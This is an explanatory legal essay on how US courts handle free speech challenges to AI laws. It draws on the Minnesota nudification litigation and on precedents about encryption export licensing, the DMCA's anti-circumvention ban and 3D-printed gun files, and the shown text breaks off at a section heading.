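# Free speech challenges to AI laws: restricting what models can do versus how they are used

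## Kinds of AI rule and how courts test laws that touch speech

In a free speech challenge to an AI law, a company, a user or an advocacy group asks a court to suspend or strike down the law because it restricts expression. In the United States, these challenges rest on the First Amendment, which bars both Congress and the states from "abridging the freedom of speech." Courts applying human-rights treaties instead use a proportionality test, which requires a restriction to have a basis in law and to be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. American suits multiplied between 2024 and 2026, as states began to legislate on fake images, chatbots and the companies that build AI models. The outcome of such a suit depends a good deal on whether the law regulates the tool or the person using it.

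Four kinds of rule recur in AI laws. A capability rule requires a developer or provider to ensure that a model or tool cannot do a specified thing. A distribution rule limits who may publish, release or receive a model, file or piece of content. A use rule punishes a person for doing a specified thing with a tool. A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish or report information about a model.

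A single statute can combine several of these kinds of rule, and judges can test each part separately. Texas's H.B. 1181, a 2023 law on pornographic websites, required sites to check visitors' ages (a distribution rule) and display health warnings (similar to a disclosure rule). A trial judge found both parts unconstitutional. Only the age check went on to the Supreme Court, which upheld it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). Minnesota's 2026 ban on "nudification" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude, combines a capability rule with a distribution rule. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the law as governing whether a tool can have a certain feature and whether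 anyone may provide a tool that has it.

### One harm, four drafts

Suppose a legislature wants to stop realistic fake nudes of real people. It could write any of these:

- Capability: a provider must ensure that its tool cannot generate a realistic nude image of an identifiable person.
- Distribution: no one may offer a tool that can generate such an image.
- Use: no one may share such an image.
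- Disclosure: a provider must report each year what safeguards it has against such images.

The capability draft regulates the provider, who has to comply before any user makes a request. Most of the speech it blocks is the users', and some of that speech is lawful. For example, an adult may want a nude picture of herself, or a couple may agree to make pictures of each other. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised this objection when it sued over Minnesota's law, and also argued that the law's definition of an intimate part covers body parts people routinely show in public. A provider also can't tell from a photograph whether the person consented, so the safe way to comply is to refuse all intimate images. If providers are penalized for every image they miss but not for excess caution, they will probably refuse some swimwear images too.

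The distribution draft regulates whoever offers the tool, which could include an app store or a hobbyist posting a file as well as the developer, and the duty arises at release. How much lawful speech is lost depends on whether the feature can be removed without affecting the rest of the tool. According to Minnesota's brief, xAI concedes that it can selectively switch off the relevant feature of its Grok Imagine tool, so the draft requires little more of a hosted service like that one than the capability draft does. But when a developer publishes model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, anyone who downloads them can retrain the model and undo a block. That developer may be able to comply only by not publishing, which would prevent people from using the model to make coloring pages and restore family photographs as well as to make nudes.

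The use draft applies to the person who shares the image and leaves the tool unchanged. Without further conditions, it also covers lawful speech, including a woman posting a generated picture of herself and a victim showing the fake to a lawyer. Legislatures usually add conditions to prevent this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces Minnesota's 2023 law on election deepfakes, which covers only a person who "knows or reasonably should know" that the item is a deepfake, only within 90 days before an election, and only where the depicted person did not consent. Such conditions are easy to attach to a use rule because a court can find out what one defendant knew about one image. But a use rule acts later than a rule on the tool and reaches fewer offenders. Minnesota's lawyers argue that the injury happens when the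 tool makes the picture, and they cite testimony that more than half of victims do not know who did it.

The disclosure draft makes the provider speak on a fixed schedule when it would rather keep quiet, though it removes no images. American courts take that burden seriously. *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, an essay by the free speech group FIRE, cites *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that California probably could not make social media companies publish and report their content moderation practices. Courts apply a looser standard when a law requires purely factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, but the requirement still fails if it is unduly burdensome. Judges disagree about what counts as undue. Two appeals courts reviewed state laws making platforms explain to users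 why a post was removed. One thought that explaining millions of decisions a day was too much, and the other thought the platforms only had to expand a complaints process they already ran.

### How a US court works through a challenge

A judge normally first decides whether the rule regulates speech at all. If it regulates conduct and has no real effect on expression, the government needs only a rational reason for it. Courts can disagree about whether a rule regulates speech or conduct. Colorado banned licensed counselors from practicing conversion therapy on minors, and two lower courts treated the ban as a rule about professional conduct. The Supreme Court reversed on March 31, 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*. The counselor who sued only talked to her clients, and *The First Amendment in Therapy* reports that the Court held that the law, as applied to her, regulated speech according to viewpoint.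 In software cases, the same dispute arises over functional code, meaning code considered for what it makes a machine do rather than what it tells a person.

If speech is involved, the judge must decide whose speech it is. This is awkward for a capability rule because the provider must comply, but the pictures the rule prevents would mostly be the users'. The closest guidance comes from cases about hosting other people's speech, which the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). A newspaper did not have to print a politician's reply, and parade organizers did not have to admit a group whose message they rejected. But a shopping mall did have to let people hand out leaflets, and law schools had to accept military recruiters. The newspaper and the parade each had an expressive product that the government's order would have altered, which the mall and the recruiting office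 lacked.

In *Moody* the justices treated Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage like a newspaper's editorial choices, because the companies write and apply standards about what they will carry. They left open the case of a feed whose algorithm responds only to what users do. An image generator that draws what users request looks closer to the open case, but the company behind it has also written rules about what it will refuse to draw, and those look rather like editorial standards. I know of no clear way to classify such a tool, and the courts have not settled the question.

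The next issue is whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. Such laws are "presumptively unconstitutional", a phrase Justice Gorsuch repeated in the *Chiles* opinion, according to SCOTUSblog. All the drafts above single out nudity, and deciding whether they cover a picture requires looking at it, so a challenger will call them content-based. Minnesota answers that its purpose is to prevent a kind of victimization, whatever idea the picture conveys, and that a law can be content-neutral even if applying it requires looking at the speech.

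The level of scrutiny usually depends on whether and how a law restricts protected speech. Under strict scrutiny, which normally applies to content-based laws, the government must show that its law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws and to laws that burden protected speech only incidentally. Such laws must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Rational-basis review, the most lenient level, applies to laws that restrict only unprotected speech.

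Two Supreme Court cases about children and online pornography show how much the level of scrutiny affects whether a court finds that a law fits its aim. In 2004 the Court applied strict scrutiny and kept a federal law on hold because the government had not shown that filtering software on home computers would work less well. Opponents of H.B. 1181 made the same point about filters in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Six justices applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a state need not pick the least restrictive means, and the argument failed.

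The majority chose the milder test because Texas could lawfully keep this material from minors, and the burden on adults was a side effect of checking ages. Justice Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that a law triggered by the amount of sexual content on a website regulates speech directly. States defending a capability rule will want to borrow the majority's reasoning and argue that the rule targets unprotected images and blocks lawful ones only incidentally. That argument is weaker for a capability rule because an adult in Texas could still see the material after proving her age, whereas under the capability draft an adult who wants a picture of herself cannot get it from that tool at all.

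### Speech the First Amendment does not protect

The Supreme Court lists obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct as historically unprotected, and child sexual abuse material is unprotected too. The legal definition of obscenity is narrower than the everyday one and does not cover ordinary adult nudity. A work is obscene only if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

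The Supreme Court is reluctant to add categories of unprotected speech. In 2011 it declined to treat violent video games like obscenity and struck down California's ban on selling them to minors. FIRE notes that the justices have never recognized an exception for photorealistic images of another person or for false speech in general. In its brief, Minnesota counts nonconsensual sexual images as unprotected and cites a 2020 decision by its own supreme court. But that court upheld a law against sharing real private images because the law passed strict scrutiny.

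Most of these categories depend on facts that the image itself doesn't show. Defamation requires a false statement that harms a reputation, and fraud requires an intent to gain by deceit. A use rule can be limited to speech in these categories, because a court judges a single act after it happens. An image tool receives only a photograph and a request, so a capability rule will tend to restrict lawful pictures along with unlawful ones.

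### Prior restraint and overbreadth

A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before it happens. American courts are more hostile to it than to punishment afterwards, because it silences the speaker before anyone has proved that the speech was unlawful. In 1931 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers, and in 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Capability and distribution rules also apply early, so challengers may call them prior restraints. A statute that forbids something and penalizes violations later usually falls outside the technical definition, while a rule that a developer must get an official's permission before releasing a tool comes much closer to it.

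A law is overbroad if it restricts too much protected speech relative to its legitimate applications. A court that finds a law overbroad can refuse to enforce it against anyone. The doctrine also lets a litigant assert other people's rights, which matters to a company when the speech at issue is its users'. Minnesota argues that xAI cannot assert its users' rights this way because it bans and even sues users for making nudified images, so its interests conflict with theirs.

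### Facial and as-applied challenges

In a facial challenge, a party argues that a law is invalid in general, while in an as-applied challenge, the party argues only that the law is invalid as it operates on them. *Chiles* was an as-applied challenge, so Colorado's ban stays on the books even though the Court sharply narrowed its reach, as Boso points out in *Chiles v. Salazar*.

Companies often prefer facial challenges because one win strikes down the whole statute. *Moody* made facial challenges harder to win. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms remove, rank or label posts, and two trade associations brought facial challenges before the laws took effect. The appeals courts split, and both focused mainly on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because neither court had compared the laws' unconstitutional applications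 with their constitutional ones.

To make that comparison, a court must first determine which activities and actors the law covers. The justices wondered whether the two laws reached Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy or payments on Venmo. The court must then decide which applications violate the First Amendment and weigh them against the rest. The challenger wins only if a substantial number of applications are unconstitutional "judged in relation to the statute's plainly legitimate sweep". Outside free speech law, the test is even harder to meet because a challenger must generally show that the law has no valid applications.

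In this comparison, the capability draft's legitimate applications would include the nonconsensual nudes that a state may forbid, obscene images and sexual images of children. Its unconstitutional applications would include consensual self-portraits and any satire, art or medical illustration the tool would otherwise have made. A challenger needs more than a few sympathetic examples, and Minnesota argues that xAI pleaded no figures for the lawful images its tool produces. A ban on sharing that requires proof of knowledge and lack of consent leaves a challenger with far fewer unconstitutional applications to cite.

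The majority ordered the comparison and also explained why Texas would probably lose on the main feeds. How firmly that explanation binds lower courts is open to dispute. Justice Alito, who agreed only with the result, called most of it "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks the decision did not need (Hudson, 2024, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*).

### What an early ruling decides

Most of the AI cases so far have produced rulings on a preliminary injunction, a court order suspending a law while the lawsuit continues. The judge weighs how likely the challenger is to win, whether the challenger faces irreparable harm (harm that money cannot later repair) without the order, how that harm compares with the harm the order would do to others, and the public interest. When the government is the opponent, the last two factors merge.

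A judge who blocks a law during a lawsuit and explains why has normally found that the challenger will probably win. A judge can refuse to block it based on any factor, and may never reach the constitutional question. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Minnesota, left the state's election deepfake law in force because a legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask for relief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). In September the trial judge in xAI's challenge to the state's AI nudification law found no irreparable harm and did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). On October 2 the Eighth Circuit suspended that law during xAI's appeal in a one-sentence order that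 gave no reasons, according to CBS Minnesota's account in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The order may reflect some sympathy for xAI's free speech claim, but outsiders can't tell how much, or which part of the statute troubled the judges.

Many federal courts treat any likely loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm, so the first factor, likelihood of success, tends to decide the motion, and even a denial often shows what the judge thinks of the law. The Eighth Circuit requires a separate showing of harm. In 2026, it reversed an injunction in *Maixner v. Eidsness* solely because that showing was missing, without saying who was likely to win.

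## Encryption code and copy-protection tools

In two sets of cases, American judges worked out how to treat software that both expresses ideas and performs functions. In the 1990s, federal officials required a license to send encryption software abroad. In 1998, Congress banned tools that break the digital locks on films and other copyrighted works. Both rules restricted the distribution of software based on its function. Challenges to the licensing rule did better in court than challenges to the ban, although the best-known ruling against licensing no longer counts as precedent.

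### What needed an export license

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies depend on intercepting foreign messages, so the government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption. Until late 1996 the State Department did this through its munitions list, which also covered tanks and body armor. President Clinton then moved nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, which generally required a license for exports to every country except Canada.

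Under the Commerce rules, putting a program on the internet without taking steps to keep foreigners from downloading it counted as exporting it. The rules exempted other software that was already public or came out of basic research, but not encryption software. Printed code was exempt, so an author could mail a book of encryption programs to Paris but needed a license to post one of them on a website. Officials decided each license application by asking whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests."

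### The book and the diskette

In 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints several encryption programs as source code, the text that programmers write and read. (A compiler must translate source code into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.) The department had no objection to the book, but it classed a diskette containing the same source code as a defense article.

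Karn sued and lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge Charles Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code and the programmer's comments in it. He found the rule content-neutral because officials restricted the diskette to keep foreign intelligence targets from hiding their messages, not because they objected to any idea in the code. He then applied a form of intermediate scrutiny, the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, the 1968 case in which the Supreme Court let the government punish a man for burning his draft card.

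Karn argued that the same code was already available abroad and that the National Security Agency could break some of it. The objection was reasonable, since a rule that achieves little is hard to justify. Richey treated it as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and declined to examine it. He also noted that Karn had not identified anything that prevented him from spreading the same information by other means.

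*Karn* has little force as precedent. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the rules had moved to the Commerce Department, without ruling on the constitutional issues. Karn's prior restraint challenge also covered only separate provisions on "technical data," which the government had never applied to him. So Richey did not consider whether the license process for the diskette had adequate safeguards, the question that decided the next case.

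### Bernstein and the safeguards for licensing

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. The export rules did not cover one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. Bernstein showed that anyone could build an encryption system from one, partly to argue that the rules were absurd. His source code was less than four printed pages long and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department still told him he needed a license to publish the code, his academic paper about it and instructions in English. After he sued, it dropped the license requirement for the paper.

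The trial judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled for him. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes her April 1996 ruling as the first to hold that source code is speech for First Amendment purposes. The government appealed, and in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her judgment two to one.

Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, first asked whether Bernstein could bring a facial challenge to the rules without applying for a license. The Supreme Court allows this when a licensing scheme gives officials wide power to suppress speech and is closely enough connected to expression. The rules clearly gave officials that power. To find the connection to expression, Fletcher relied on statements from cryptographers that they use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state a method precisely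 so that others can test it. The government offered no evidence against this. It argued that source code differs from a blueprint or a recipe because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher rejected the idea that "one drop" of functionality cancels constitutional protection. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this would not justify licensing speech.

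She then turned to the safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before theaters could show them. Under *Freedman*, a licensing scheme for speech needs:

- a short, fixed period in which officials must decide;
- prompt review by a court;
- a censor who has to go to court and prove that the government may suppress the speech.

The encryption rules set a 90-day deadline, but officials could meet it by referring the application to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the agency, which had to answer "within a reasonable time." No court could review the final decision. Because the rules failed on timing and court review, Fletcher did not decide whether officials also had to go to court themselves to defend a refusal, a question on which Supreme Court justices have disagreed. She added that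 court review would probably not have saved the rules, because they set no real limits that a judge could use to check a refusal.

All three judges, including the dissenter, agreed that officials' purpose is irrelevant to whether a licensing scheme is a prior restraint. The argument that won *Karn* for the government, that it cared only about what the code did, therefore had no bearing on this part of the case. The government also did not claim that publishing Snuffle would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation, the standard that two justices set out in the Pentagon Papers case, so the panel did not have to consider what officials could do about software that would.

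Judge T.G. Nelson, dissenting, thought the majority had focused on the few academics who discuss encryption code, when most people who obtain it just want to keep their messages secret. He considered exporting code mostly conduct, like supplying someone with a tool, and would have let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to him. Judge Myron Bright voted with Fletcher but wrote that Nelson's view had some validity.

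Fletcher called her holding narrow. She wrote that much software "surely" is not expressive, and she left open whether object code has enough connection to expression to matter.

On September 30, 1999, less than five months after the panel's opinion, the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case, and their order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion. The Commerce Department amended its rules in January 2000. The rehearing never took place because the dispute had become moot, according to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about files for 3D-printed guns. Lawyers can still cite the panel's reasoning as persuasive, but no court has to follow it. That matters for critics of the 2026 export controls on AI models, who will probably want to rely on *Bernstein*.

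### Junger

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. It let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained such code, but said an electronic version would need a license if it contained controlled software. The trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that encryption source code is too functional for the First Amendment to protect.

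The Sixth Circuit reversed the lower court in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. He wrote that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, which he thought called for intermediate scrutiny. He also quoted a Supreme Court requirement that the government show harms that are "real, not merely conjectural." His approach was much less deferential to the government than Judge Richey's in *Karn*, though Martin accepted that national security can outweigh free speech and found that the record did not settle which should prevail.

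Unlike *Bernstein*, this opinion still binds the federal courts in its circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. But the judges did not rule on whether the licenses were constitutional. The rules had changed after they heard argument, so they sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether Junger could bring a facial challenge to the new version. The AAUP, an association of university professors that filed a brief supporting Junger, noted that the government had eased only some of the restrictions.

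### The ban on tools that break digital locks

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits people from getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. That is a use rule. The statute separately prohibits people from making, offering or providing tools for the purpose, and it does this through three tests. A tool is illegal if it meets any one of them:

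- *Design.* Someone designed or produced it primarily to get around an access control.
- *Other uses.* It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from getting around one.
- *Marketing.* The person supplying it, or someone acting with that person, markets it for getting around one, and the supplier knows this.

These tests cover any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof." Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt people when the law impedes their lawful use of copyrighted works, but the exemptions apply only to getting around a lock, not to distributing tools for doing so.

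The tests reached the appeals courts because of a program called DeCSS. In 1999, Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed DVD player program and extracted the keys that unlock films. DeCSS removed the encryption from a DVD so that a user could copy the film like any other file. Johansen seems to have wanted to play DVDs on the Linux operating system, which had no licensed player. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted an article about DeCSS on its website and included the code. He testified that omitting the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture.

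Eight film studios sued Corley in January 2000, and that month a judge ordered him to take the code down. He complied but kept linking to other sites that had it. After a trial, Judge Lewis Kaplan permanently barred him from posting the code or knowingly linking to it. The Second Circuit affirmed in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001).

Johansen's interest in Linux did not help Corley. The judges observed that even if the finding on DeCSS's design rested on a misreading of its purpose, Corley would still have been liable under the marketing test because he had promoted the program for copying DVDs.

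### How the judges separated function from expression

Judge Jon Newman, who wrote the opinion, began by agreeing with much of Corley's argument. He reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and that programmers share ideas in code as musicians do in notes. Instructions that a person can understand count as speech, he concluded, even when a computer can also carry them out. Newman applied this to object code as well as source code, going further than the *Bernstein* panel.

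Newman disagreed with Corley about how much First Amendment protection code should receive. Corley's lawyers compared code to a blueprint or a recipe. Newman replied that a person must understand a blueprint and act on it before it achieves anything, while a program can do its work at the click of a mouse. He therefore separated code's speech component from its functional component and asked which one the law targeted. The ban applied to DeCSS because the program could decrypt a DVD, and it would have applied even if no human could read the code. He compared it to a ban on trafficking in skeleton keys that open jail cells, even if some of the keys have a slogan on them. He concluded that the ban was content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny.

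The government's interest in preventing unauthorized access to encrypted copyrighted works was clearly substantial. The harder issue was whether the ban burdened much more speech than necessary. Newman acknowledged that Congress could have punished only the people who broke the encryption. That alternative might have invalidated the ban under strict scrutiny, but it did not under the milder test, and Corley had suggested no way to publish the readable part of DeCSS without also giving the working tool to everyone on the internet.

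This argument has an obvious gap, since DeCSS does no damage until someone chooses to use it. Judge Kaplan had addressed this at length, and Newman quoted him. Kaplan wrote that when pirates needed a printing press, a publisher could usually trace the copies back and stop the infringement at its source. With DeCSS, every recipient could copy the film and also pass on a perfect copy of the tool, so harm could spread faster than anyone could find those responsible. The evidence that harm had spread this way was indirect. Advertisements for pirated DVDs had risen sharply after the program's release, and websites about compressing films recommended it.

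Kaplan was more careful about links, because someone who faced liability for every link to a site containing DeCSS might stop linking to useful sites. He required clear and convincing evidence that the person knew the code was on the other site, knew that offering it was illegal, and created or kept the link in order to spread it. Legislatures often attach similar knowledge requirements to rules about use. The appeals court upheld the order on links without deciding whether the Constitution requires a test that strict.

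Newman and Richey both relied on the principle that the government's purpose determines whether a law is content-neutral. But in 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* that a law that singles out a subject on its face is content-based, even if the government's purpose is innocent. A ban on a function may well still count as content-neutral, since the ability to decrypt a DVD is not a topic of discussion.

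### Green: breaking a lock as conduct

Matthew Green, a computer science professor, and Andrew Huang, an inventor, challenged the copy-protection law in 2016. They argued that it prevents fair use, the limited copying that copyright law allows for purposes such as criticism and teaching. On their first appeal, the judges affirmed the denial of a preliminary injunction and sent the case back, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary, *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2022). The Association of American Publishers, which filed a brief in the litigation, describes that ruling as a rejection of Green and Huang's as-applied challenge, which is a bit strong for a decision about temporary relief.

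Green and Huang's facial challenge failed in the D.C. Circuit's *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024). According to Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA*, the judges held that the law regulates conduct, not speech, and so does not implicate the First Amendment. The publishers' summary compares the ban on breaking digital locks to a ban on trespass. The ruling goes further than *Corley*, where Newman accepted that the law burdened some speech but found the burden justified. The difference may be partly due to the type of challenge. Corley was defending his own publication of readable code, while Green and Huang wanted the law struck down for everyone, including people who break a lock without expressing anything.

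Green and Huang also argued, in a reply brief by their lawyers at EFF (2024), a digital rights group, that the Librarian's exemption process works like a speech license without any of the safeguards. The judges disagreed because they saw no "close enough nexus to expression", as Mondaq's *DMCA Survives Another First Amendment Challenge* reports. Fletcher had applied the same test in *Bernstein* and found a close enough connection. She looked at how cryptographers use code, whereas the *Green* judges looked at everyone who might break a digital lock, which is closer to the approach Nelson took in his dissent. A challenger's chances therefore depend a lot on whose activity the judges treat as typical.

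### Why the license was weaker than the ban

Official discretion explains most of the difference. Under the export rules, an official could refuse permission on a vague standard, take as long as the President allowed and avoid court review. Under the copy-protection law, Congress had defined what was illegal, and the studios had to prove in court that DeCSS met the definition. Corley lost the right to post the code before his trial, so a fixed ban can also silence someone early, but a judge made that decision after a hearing.

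The Supreme Court has held that even when the government may prohibit a manner of speaking altogether, it may not let an official grant exceptions at will. A flat ban on exporting encryption code would therefore have avoided the objection that defeated the licensing requirement, although it would have stopped more people from publishing. It would have faced other objections, and Fletcher warned that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". A legislature that wants to let officials grant exceptions has to set criteria and deadlines for their decisions and give applicants access to the courts.

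The purpose tests also made the tool ban narrower than the export rules. The export rules covered encryption software whether its author wrote it for banks, diplomats or terrorists, and using encryption was normally legal. Fletcher thought it might help people recover some of the privacy they had lost to email and cell phones. The copy-protection law left most software alone because it has nothing to do with breaking digital locks, and breaking those locks was usually illegal in itself. Newman's First Amendment analysis relied mainly on what DeCSS could do and less on the purpose tests, which had their effect earlier by keeping word processors and camcorders out of court.

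The judges disagreed about whether having other ways to speak helps justify a restriction. Richey counted it against Karn that he could spread the same information in print. In *Corley*, the judges noted that a critic could still quote a film's dialogue or record the screen with a camcorder, even if the copy was worse. Fletcher gave this kind of argument no weight. She remarked that Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations, but that this would not justify making economists get approval for theirs. The judges disagreed because they applied different doctrines. Under intermediate scrutiny, a judge asks how much speech the rule restricts, so other ways to speak are relevant. Prior restraint law is concerned with an official's power over what people publish, and the option of using a different format does not reduce that power.

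### Would the three tests fit an AI model?

Suppose Congress copied the three tests into a law against tools for breaking into computers. A company sells a general-purpose AI model that writes essays, tutors children and debugs software, but can also find and exploit security flaws. The law would not cover this model, because the company did not design it primarily for break-ins, its other uses are worth a great deal of money, and the advertising never mentions hacking. A much weaker model that someone retrained on malicious code and advertised to criminals would be covered under all three tests. So the law would catch specialized tools but miss the most capable models, which may be more dangerous.

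The words "component, or part thereof" would narrow that gap somewhat. A file written to strip a model's safety training is a component with one main purpose, even though the model has thousands of purposes. A button in an image app that undresses the person in a photograph would probably count too. The wording is harder to apply to an ability that a model picked up from general training, because nobody designed the ability and it may not be a separate part of the model.

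Legislators could write a capability rule by dropping the purpose tests and asking only what the model can do. *Corley* gives this approach some support, because Newman based his argument for content neutrality only on the code's function. It gives less support on whether the burden on speech would be acceptable. DeCSS did essentially one thing, so an order against it deprived the public of little else. An order against releasing a general-purpose model because of one ability would also deprive the public of its other uses, such as writing essays and tutoring. The case would be closer to *Corley* if the developer could remove that ability without removing the others.

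A model's output can also fall on either side of Newman's line between programs and recipes. A model that breaks into a server itself resembles DeCSS, while a model's explanation of how to make a poison is more like a recipe, which does nothing until a person reads it and acts. The government would have trouble defending a rule against such explanations as a rule about function, so it would have to argue that they are unprotected speech. The precedents on instructions are mixed. Newman cited decisions that denied protection to instructions for building a bomb and for evading taxes, and one that protected instructions for a dangerous sex act.

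Courts can treat words as function rather than protected speech. A year before *Corley*, the same court considered a program that gave users signals to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing", and the judges held that the program, sold on those terms, did not generate protected speech. They conceded that the signals might be speech for a customer who treated them as advice to think about. Most people who question a chatbot presumably treat its answers more like advice, but an owner who lets an AI system trade automatically does not.

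Model weights raise a further problem because people can barely read them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, which they read as holding that object code is not speech. But Fletcher gave no opinion on object code, and Newman thought programmers could communicate through it, so the precedents are weaker support than Mark and Scher suggest. Their conclusion may still be right, because nobody learns much from looking at billions of numbers and most people download weights to run a model. However, researchers also publish weights for others to study, and a developer could present that as communication between experts, much as Bernstein did with Snuffle. Under the Third Circuit's 2026 test for code, the developer would have to show such an expressive use before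 the First Amendment applied.

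## Files for 3D-printed guns

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, announced its test for code on February 12, 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The case concerned a New Jersey law that made it a crime to send most state residents files for 3D-printing a gun. Seven months later, California instead required new printers to eventually block the printing of guns.

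### What the files do and what New Jersey banned

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes what it calls "digital firearms information." Its best-known files are for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that has no serial number and that police cannot trace. Others cover parts for AR-15 rifles. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), the company's lawyers say the files have been downloaded millions of times.

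The complaint describes two types of design file. Computer-aided design (CAD) files let a person build and alter a digital model of an object, but they are not ready to print. Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files also hold digital models and are ready to print. The company also distributes ordinary text, including notes on federal gun laws.

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue unless the company stopped publishing the files for the state's residents. It took them offline and mailed them to customers on USB drives instead. In November the legislature created two crimes. A use rule forbids anyone without a manufacturer's license to 3D-print a gun or gun part. A distribution rule forbids sending an unlicensed person in New Jersey any digital model that "may be used to program" a printer to make one. Posting a file online for free counts as distributing it, wherever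 the sender is. The company put its files back online in 2020 but now screens out unlicensed people in New Jersey.

### Eight years of procedure

The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members want the files, sued in Texas in 2018. The Texas judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction over New Jersey's attorney general. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, reversed that ruling, and the judge then sent the claims to New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit later held that the transfer was wrong, but by then it could only ask for the case back, and the New Jersey trial court refused three times.

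In 2023 that court dismissed the suit because the complaint did not include enough facts to show whether the files were expressive. The judge offered the plaintiffs a chance to rewrite the complaint and told them what information he needed. They declined and appealed, presumably because they wanted a ruling that all code is speech. The appeals judges therefore had no testimony about how people use the files, whereas the judges in *Bernstein* had statements from cryptographers.

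### When code counts as speech

Judge Cheryl Krause, who wrote the opinion, distinguished coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies at all, from protection, which is whether it defeats the law in question. Older cases tend to conflate the two. If code isn't covered, the state does not have to justify its law under strict or intermediate scrutiny.

She held that code can be covered but that judges may not assume so, because all code is functional. The person claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code that the law burdens involves communicating ideas. Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose, use or intent, falls outside the First Amendment. To decide whether a use is expressive, the Third Circuit told judges to look at:

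- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- what it is for, whether performing a function, expressing an idea or both;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Krause rejected the comparison with sheet music that had persuaded the judges in *Junger*. She reasoned that playing music is always expressive, while code can do things that express nothing. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who noted that robbing a bank is a good way to teach someone to rob one, but nobody thinks this makes robbery speech. If the First Amendment covered all code, the state would have to defend a ban on ransomware as a speech restriction.

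The plaintiffs also argued that the files are information and that distributing information is speech. They relied on a 2001 Supreme Court case about a recording of an illegally intercepted phone call. Krause replied that the purpose of the delivery had mattered in that case too, because people pass on such a recording so that others can learn what the speakers said. She thought the gun files were closer to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products, like a compass, even though they are full of information.

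### Why this complaint failed

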